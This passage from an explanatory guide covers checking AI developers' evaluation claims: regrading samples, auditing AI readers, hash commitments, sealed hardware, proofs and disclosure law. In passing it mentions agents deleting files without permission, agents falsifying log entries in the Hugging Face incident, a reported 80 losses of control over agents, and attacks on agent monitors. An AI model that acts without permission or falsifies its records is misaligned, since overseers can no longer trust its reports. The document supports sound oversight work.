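The quickest way to recompute a score is to add up the grades in the sample files. This catches any mistakes in the company's arithmetic, but not in the grades themselves. To catch those, the checker has to regrade the outputs, or at least enough of them to estimate how often the original grader was wrong.

For Alder, the checker searches each transcript for commands that delete files and looks for permission before each one. The checker finds 12 failures in the 300 published runs and 15 in the 40 runs that timed out, so the company's grades were right.

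Batzner and colleagues compared official results with their own reruns one answer at a time, using three models and 14 tests from HELM, another evaluation program, and found several problems. On one reasoning test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia gave real answers and scored low, but above zero. On another test, the official run and the rerun had no questions in common, even though both had followed the same instructions, because the rows in the data were in a different order and the software therefore picked different questions. Anyone who compared only the average scores would probably have attributed the differences to the models.

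Grading rules can also cause large errors. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks used by METR, that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, graders accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

### How many transcripts to read

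A random sample can show how common a problem is, including problems the company never looked for. If a problem affects a share *p* of transcripts, the chance that *n* randomly chosen transcripts are all free of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose the checker reads 100 transcripts and finds no grading errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^100, which equals 5% when *p* is 2.95%. The checker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. When the checker finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of transcripts gives approximately this limit. If the checker finds one error in the 100, the limit rises to about 4.7%.

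The same formula gives the number of transcripts to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a problem:

| Share of transcripts with the problem | Transcripts to read |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers assume a very large log and a checker who never misses anything. In a log of only 340 transcripts, each transcript is a larger share of the whole, so reading 118 would be enough to find a problem that affects seven of them (about 2%). If the checker overlooks a fifth of the affected transcripts they read, finding a 2% problem in a large log requires reading 186 transcripts instead of 149.

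The checker must draw the sample from all 340 runs, because the 300 published ones include no timeouts. In a random sample of 100 from the full log, about 12 would be timeouts, and four or five of those would contain a failure.

Even if the checker finds no grading mistakes in a sample of 100 transcripts, up to eight of the 340 could still have the wrong grade at the 95% confidence level, which is a lot compared with 27 failures. The checker should therefore also read all 27 failed transcripts, along with any timeouts not in the sample.

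*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests other transcripts to pick deliberately, such as runs that nearly reached a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and tasks where repeated attempts gave very different scores. These are good places to find problems, but the checker can't use them to estimate how common a problem is, because problems will be more frequent in them than in the log as a whole.

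### Testing the AI readers

Checkers who use an AI model to read long transcripts need to find out how often it is wrong. Usually, people label a set of transcripts without seeing the model's answers, and the checkers compare the two sets of labels. This comparison gives the model's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall, which is the share of real cases that it finds.

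Kirgis and colleagues measured both in their search for faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline. They treated their own manual labels as correct and compared them with labels from two AI models and a human team from Amazon that had reviewed the same 50 tasks.

| Reader | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 83% | 80% |

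The AI models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. The human teams disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks, and Sonnet 4.5's results differed from those of Kirgis and colleagues on ten, so some of the apparent AI errors may be matters of judgment. Kirgis and colleagues also did their manual check after the AI models' first pass, which may have influenced them and made the models look more accurate.

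Precision would be much worse for a rare problem. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. If only one task in 50 had been faulty, the same error rate would have produced about 24 false flags for one real fault.

AI readers can do far better on a clearer question. For *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, researchers asked a model whether agents had refused a task and compared its answers with human labels on 400 samples. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.998 out of 1, and it was 99.0% accurate when choosing among four degrees of refusal. The guide mentions both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 in this passage, so it is unclear which model got these scores. After reviewing the results, the researchers rewrote one of the definitions and tested the new version on the same samples. New samples would have been a fairer test,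 since a definition written to fix particular mistakes will naturally do well on the samples that contained them.

Whether an agent deleted a file is more like the question about refusals than the one about faulty tasks, so an AI reader would probably do well on Alder's log, but the checker should still test it on that log. Models newer than the 2025 ones in these studies may be more accurate, but the guide recommends repeating the validation whenever the model changes. It also recommends making the AI cite the relevant lines, because AI readers sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

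People often check only the transcripts the AI flagged. Kapoor and colleagues did this with a sample of the cases Docent found in their logs. This measures precision well, but it can't show what the AI missed. Suppose an AI reader flags 30 of Alder's 340 runs. If the checker reads 100 of the other 310 at random and finds no failures, there could still be up to seven among the remaining 210, at the 95% confidence level.

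### Excerpts and the order of events

Suppose the company's report also quotes a run in which Alder wrote, "I'll check with you before I remove this folder." The checker finds the full transcript and confirms that the excerpt represents that run fairly, because Alder did ask, waited for an answer and kept the folder when the user said no.

The checker then counts the runs in which Alder faced the same choice. In 85 of the 340 runs, Alder tried to delete a file that required permission. It asked in 58 of them and went ahead without asking in the other 27. The quoted run is therefore typical, but Alder failed to ask in 32% of these runs. A customer could not learn this from the 4.0% or 7.9% figure, because most of the tasks gave Alder no reason to delete anything.

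Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs separately before drawing conclusions from it. For example, if agents cheat only in runs that they go on to fail, the cheating is worrying but hasn't raised the score.

The checker reconstructs the order of events by sorting the runs by start time and adding the dates of any changes to the prompt, time limit, grading or exclusion rules. Suppose the last run ended on 7 March, an engineer calculated a failure rate of 7.9% on 8 March, and on 10 March the company added the rule that excludes timeouts.

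This order shows that the company chose the rule after seeing the results, but not why it did so. The engineers may have looked into a surprisingly high number and sincerely decided that the timeouts were invalid. But the company can no longer say that it was following its plan, and readers should expect it to justify the rule on other grounds.

### A second record and the developer's answer

If the company deleted some runs before handing over the log, these steps might not reveal it. The checker needs a record that the company didn't make, as when METR's researchers at OpenAI compared transcripts with the agents' message board. Suppose each of Alder's runs used one rented computer. The hosting company's invoice lists 343 computers, three of which shut down within a minute, before Alder had started. The other 340 match the log, so the log is probably complete for the computers on that invoice.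 The company could still have run other tests on its own machines.

Before publishing, the checker sends the findings to the company and asks for an explanation. This may uncover a mistake by the checker, or a record that the checker hasn't seen. The company's answer should appear next to the discrepancy, with a note on whether the log supports it. For Alder, the checker might write:

> The published failure rate of 4.0% covers 300 of 340 runs. The other 40 timed out, and 15 of them contain a failure. The failure rate over all runs is 7.9%. The company says that overloaded servers caused the timeouts. The log supports this for ten of the 40 runs, none of which contains a failure.

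This wording gives readers the numbers without accusing the company of hiding them. The checker should also list the parts of the claim that were correct, including the model version and the count of 12 failures, so that the checker's own report isn't selective.

### Arithmetic tests for readers without logs

Most readers will never see a run log, but they can sometimes tell from the published numbers that something is wrong. Nicholas Brown and James Heathers devised a test called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) for averages in psychology papers. It checks whether a reported average is possible, since the average of a fixed number of whole numbers can take only certain values.

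Suppose a developer reports a failure rate of 4.3% in 60 runs, each scored as pass or fail. Two failures would give 3.3% and three would give 5.0%, so no number of failures gives 4.3%. The reader can then look for a number of runs that does fit. Two failures in 46 or 47 runs would give 4.3%, so the developer may have left out 13 or 14 runs. It may instead have mistyped the figure, and the reader would have to ask the developer to find out.

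The test becomes weaker as the number of runs grows. With 60 runs, only about 6% of percentages with one decimal place are possible, so the test will usually catch a wrong number. With 300 runs, about 30% are possible, and with 1,000 or more, all of them are.

The company's claim about Alder passes this check, since 12 failures in 300 runs is exactly 4.0%. But if the company had mentioned elsewhere in its report that it ran the test 340 times, a reader could have found the problem without the log. Thirteen failures in 340 runs would be 3.8% and fourteen would be 4.1%, so a rate of 4.0% can't have come from all 340 runs.

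The GRIM test works on pass-or-fail results only if every run counts equally. A score that includes partial credit, or that averages several tasks with different numbers of runs, can take many more values. Readers should check how the developer calculated the score before calling it impossible.

If a report omits the number of runs, a reader can also estimate it from the published standard error. For independent pass-or-fail runs with a rate *p*, the number of runs is about *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the square of the standard error. A rate of 4.0% with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points implies between about 290 and 350 runs, after allowing for rounding. If the developer claimed 1,000 runs, the standard error should have been about 0.6 points.

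The simplest test is to compare numbers that appear more than once. Reuel and colleagues report 10 interviews and 101,843 results in their abstract, but 12 and 101,955 in their introduction. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* describes a database of 1,247 transcripts and a validation set of 25% of the data, or about 312 transcripts, but then gives results for 400. Such differences often arise because authors update one part of a paper and forget another, or describe two datasets as if they were one. They are still worth reporting to the authors, who can usually clear them up in a sentence.

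## Keeping records complete, unaltered and open to inspection

The company behind Alder added its rule on timeouts two days after an engineer calculated the failure rate. The checker could see this only because the company had recorded the dates accurately. A less honest company could have backdated the rule, or deleted the 15 failures among the timeouts before handing over the log. Cryptography makes backdating very hard but does much less to prevent deletion.

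### Fixing a test plan with a hash

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and even a small change gives a very different one. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody can work out the file from its code except by guessing.

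A developer can use a hash to fix a test plan without showing it to anyone:

1. Write the plan, including the number of runs, the scoring rule and what to do about timeouts.
2. Add a long random number, so that outsiders can't discover a short plan by hashing likely guesses.
3. Hash the file and publish the code somewhere the developer can't alter or backdate, such as a newspaper or a public register.
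4. Run the test.
5. Publish the plan and the random number, so that anyone can hash them and compare the codes.

If the hashes match, the plan existed on the earlier date and hasn't changed since. To cheat, the developer would have to prepare two plans with the same hash, which would take about 2^128 attempts, or about 11 trillion years at a quintillion (10^18) attempts per second.

A much easier way to cheat is to publish the hashes of 20 different plans and later reveal only the one that suits the results. If each plan predicted a different effect and none of the effects were real, the developer would have the same 64% chance of a lucky success as a researcher who tests 20 outcomes. The register should show how many hashes each developer has published, and developers should have to reveal every plan by a fixed date.

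*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for benchmark scores, using a blockchain (a public database that many computers copy). In its pilot study, AI judges changed some of their scores after being shown information that had been hidden from them, which is a good reason to make judges commit to a score before they see such information. The blockchain mainly provides a reliable date, and any record outside the developer's control could do that.

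### Checking one transcript without seeing the rest

A developer can also hash a whole log, but a checker would then need the whole log to confirm the code. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. With four transcripts, it works as follows:

1. The developer hashes each transcript, which gives the codes A, B, C and D.
2. It joins A to B and hashes the pair to get AB, then does the same with C and D to get CD.
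3. It joins AB to CD, hashes them and publishes the result, which is the root of the tree.

Suppose a checker asks for the third transcript. The developer hands it over with two codes, D and AB. The checker hashes the transcript to get C, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the published root. If the developer has changed even one letter of the transcript, the result won't match the root. The checker learns nothing about the contents of the other three transcripts, provided the developer added a random number to each before hashing it.

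Checking one of Alder's 340 transcripts would take at most nine extra codes, and checking one of a million would take 20. The developer could publish the root first and then let the checker choose transcripts at random. The developer should also publish the number of transcripts, since the root alone doesn't show how many there are.

Website security certificates already depend on public logs of this kind. Anyone can confirm that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, with new ones added only at the end. Observers also compare roots, so a log's operator can't show different versions to different people.

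A hash tree also preserves entries that were already false when they were hashed. Agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, had falsified some entries before anyone collected the transcripts. Hashing each entry as soon as it is made, on a computer the agents can't reach, would leave much less time for tampering.

### Running the test in sealed hardware

These methods don't show that a score came from the model the developer named. To show this, a tester can use a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted and shields it from the computer's owner. The tester and the developer load the model, the test questions and the scoring program into it. The hardware hashes all three, runs the test, and produces an attestation, which is a statement of the hashes and the score signed with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for.

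*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes such a system, which publishes the attested results in a public registry. The auditor doesn't have to see the developer's model, nor the developer the auditor's questions. Users can also verify that they are using the audited model, which would have prevented the confusion over Llama 4. The prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models.

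The slowdown can be small. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured it on Nvidia's H100 chips and found it was below 7% for most typical requests to language models, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts.

Security is a bigger problem, because these systems are weakest against somebody with physical access to the machine. In 2025, TEE.fail showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from such systems, which would let an attacker forge attestations. A developer that tests its own model in its own building has this kind of access and a motive to use it. Putting the machine in somebody else's building would help. In tests of agents, an attestation also can't show whether a website or server outside the sealed hardware was genuine.

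### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a calculation gave the claimed result without revealing its private inputs. The developer's software turns the calculation into a list of equations that hold only if every step is correct. It then encodes all the intermediate values so that any error spreads widely, commits to the encoded values, and reveals a few randomly chosen pieces of them. If a false calculation would fail at least half of the possible checks, it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 randomly chosen ones, and real systems are much stricter.

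*zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor check a claimed value without rerunning the model or seeing its weights or internal calculations. The auditor knows the model's architecture, the test texts, the claimed value and a commitment to the weights, and receives a proof that the committed weights give that value. This protects trade secrets but not test questions, because the texts are part of the public statement.

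*Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a tool that hides the model's answers instead. It proves that a standard text score on a particular dataset was calculated correctly. This proof doesn't show which model wrote the answers, so a developer would also need a proof like the one in *zkLLMPoT*.

Proofs take far more computing time than sealed hardware. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, though the proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. If each of Alder's 340 runs made 1,000 calls to a model of that size, proving them all at that speed would take one machine nearly ten years. Later methods may be faster, but many leading models are probably much larger.

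The developer could instead commit to all the calls and prove only a random sample. Proving 149 calls would take about 37 hours and give a 95% chance of catching a developer that had faked 2% of all the calls.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a plan | The plan existed by a certain date and hasn't changed | Whether the developer had other plans |
| Hash tree of a log | A transcript was in the log by a certain date and hasn't changed | Whether the transcript was accurate to begin with |
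| Sealed hardware | A particular program gave this score for a particular model and test | Whether someone attacked the hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gets the claimed score on the stated test | Whether the test was any good |

### Runs that never reach the log

A developer could run a test ten times in sealed hardware and publish only the best of the ten genuine attestations. None of the four methods would reveal the other nine, because the methods apply only to records that somebody has chosen to submit.

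A run register, kept by someone other than the developer, would make such omissions easier to see. Before each run, the developer would get a number from the register and enter hashes of the plan, model and settings. Afterwards, the developer would enter the result or the reason the run stopped. Readers could then see which numbers had no result. Leaderboards could refuse unregistered runs, as medical journals did with unregistered trials.

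A developer could still run the evaluation privately first and register a later run only once it knew the model did well. This is harder in medicine, because a drug trial needs patients, doctors and an ethics committee's approval, while a private AI evaluation needs only a computer.

Billing records for computing can reveal some rehearsals. In the Alder example, the completed runs took 100 hours and the timeouts 80. If the hosting company had billed for 240 hours, the 60 unaccounted-for hours would have been enough for another 180 runs of 20 minutes each. But this check works only if the developer keeps evaluations on a separate account. A company with 100,000 processors of its own could supply 180 processor-hours in under seven seconds, which nobody would notice in its total usage.

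Another solution is to let a third party hold the test questions. Developers can't take the test without the holder, so the holder knows how many times each developer has tried. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* describes impartial third parties as well suited to keeping private test sets, mainly because this stops developers from training on the questions. The holder would also have to publish the number of attempts for readers to know it. LMArena could count Meta's private models on Chatbot Arena, but readers learned about the 27 from outside researchers.

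### Good reasons to withhold records

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends openness by default but accepts three reasons for withholding material. Some datasets contain instructions for making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Detailed records of successful jailbreaks would show others how to repeat them. And developers may train future models on published test questions, so the department advises evaluators to withhold a large share of them.

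Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing power and training. Logs can also contain personal data. Even METR's staff, who have wide access at Anthropic, can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

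Developers may also ask to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it should have a fixed limit.

Few of these reasons justify withholding the number of runs, the exclusion rules or the model version. An evaluator who can't publish a dataset can still explain how it was made and checked, and perhaps supply invented examples. A useful test of a redaction is whether the developer would also have made it if the result had been favourable. For example, the danger of publishing a toxin recipe is a reason to redact it whether the model passed or failed the test.

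### Three ways to open the record

Publishing the full record lets anyone check it, including people the developer would never have invited, so readers don't have to trust a chosen reviewer. They can also dispute one another's conclusions, as researchers did after Roche released its Tamiflu reports. Full publication is usually the best choice for tests on harmless tasks, such as repairing ordinary software, but it is a bad choice for tests on biological weapons.

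Under confidential inspection, an outsider sees the private record and publishes a finding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for this. It argues that evaluators inside a company can examine live systems and follow up unexpected discoveries, under stronger physical security than remote access allows. Banks and meat producers already have on-site inspections. Confidential inspection also allows outsiders to test systems that a company could hardly publish for everyone to attack. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

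Critics can reasonably object that the developer chooses the inspector and that readers can't check the inspector's judgment. But inspectors with confidential access aren't always lenient, as METR (2026) showed in its review of Anthropic's case on automated research.

Summaries by the developer are quick and cheap to produce, and they reveal the fewest secrets. The developer can publish one on the day it releases a model, whereas METR published that review of a February report on 8 May. The developer also knows its own system best, and a law against misleading statements can give it a reason to be careful. The weakness is that the same company runs the tests, chooses the results and writes the account.

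Developers could combine all three by publishing the counts, the settings, the harmless transcripts and the root of a hash tree, and showing the sensitive transcripts to an inspector. The inspector could check those transcripts against the public root, so readers would know that the developer hadn't prepared a special version of the log for the inspection.

### What the law requires

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for models that pose systemic risks. They must keep it for at least ten years and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps developers meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

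Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each such model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Requiring random samples prevents cherry-picking, but five is very few. If 10% of transcripts contained a problem, five random transcripts would include at least one of them only 41% of the time. The office can ask for more samples. The public gets at most a summary of the report.

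Charnock and colleagues also point to the code's Appendix 3.5, which requires evaluations by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". The code makes exceptions when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law doesn't require them to publish how many evaluation runs they made.

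SB 53 also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are made reasonably and in good faith. The word "misleading" could cover a report in which every sentence is true. But the law defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so Alder's company could probably publish its 4.0% figure without breaking the law.

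New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, Mondaq reported in April 2026. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had an unusually strong rule on records. It would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests and results for a third party to replicate the testing, for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. The act still requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it sets fines for false statements.

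Illinois' SB 315 (2026) goes further on audits. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with its rules, and to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A compliance audit checks whether a company followed the law, which is different from recomputing its scores.

General consumer law may matter as much as these statutes. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging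 Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has been open about the incident and that every major AI lab has the same problem.

The suit is also a dispute about records. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. The complaint says that Bonta's subpoenas produced only public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. No court has yet tested these claims. If the figure of 80 is right, the six incidents OpenAI described in September were a small part of the total.

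### Embedded evaluators in late 2026

In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. By late November, Anthropic had done more than OpenAI to keep this promise.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was questionable. On 18 September it named the consulting firm Accenture, and it said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. They already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

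In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and broad access, and had no veto over their findings. Reuters describes this as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. A reader should therefore check an evaluator's tier before relying on its report.

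OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to thezvi, six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company, while METR will look for misaligned behaviour in a single large training run. Transluce says in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

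These arrangements give evaluators much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

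Access to staff and their messages is especially important for finding missing runs, because a test that engineers abandoned after a bad result may be missing from the official log, but they would probably have discussed it with colleagues. thezvi also notes that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators would keep editorial control of the reports and tell readers whether any redactions affected the conclusions. OpenAI's short pilots don't meet this standard. METR's position at Anthropic comes closer, but it is too new to judge by its reports.

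Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord.

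The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in about February 2027. For now, the accord sets no common testing method or auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditors report to the companies' own board committees. Two companies could therefore both keep their promise with audits that outsiders can't compare, or perhaps even read.
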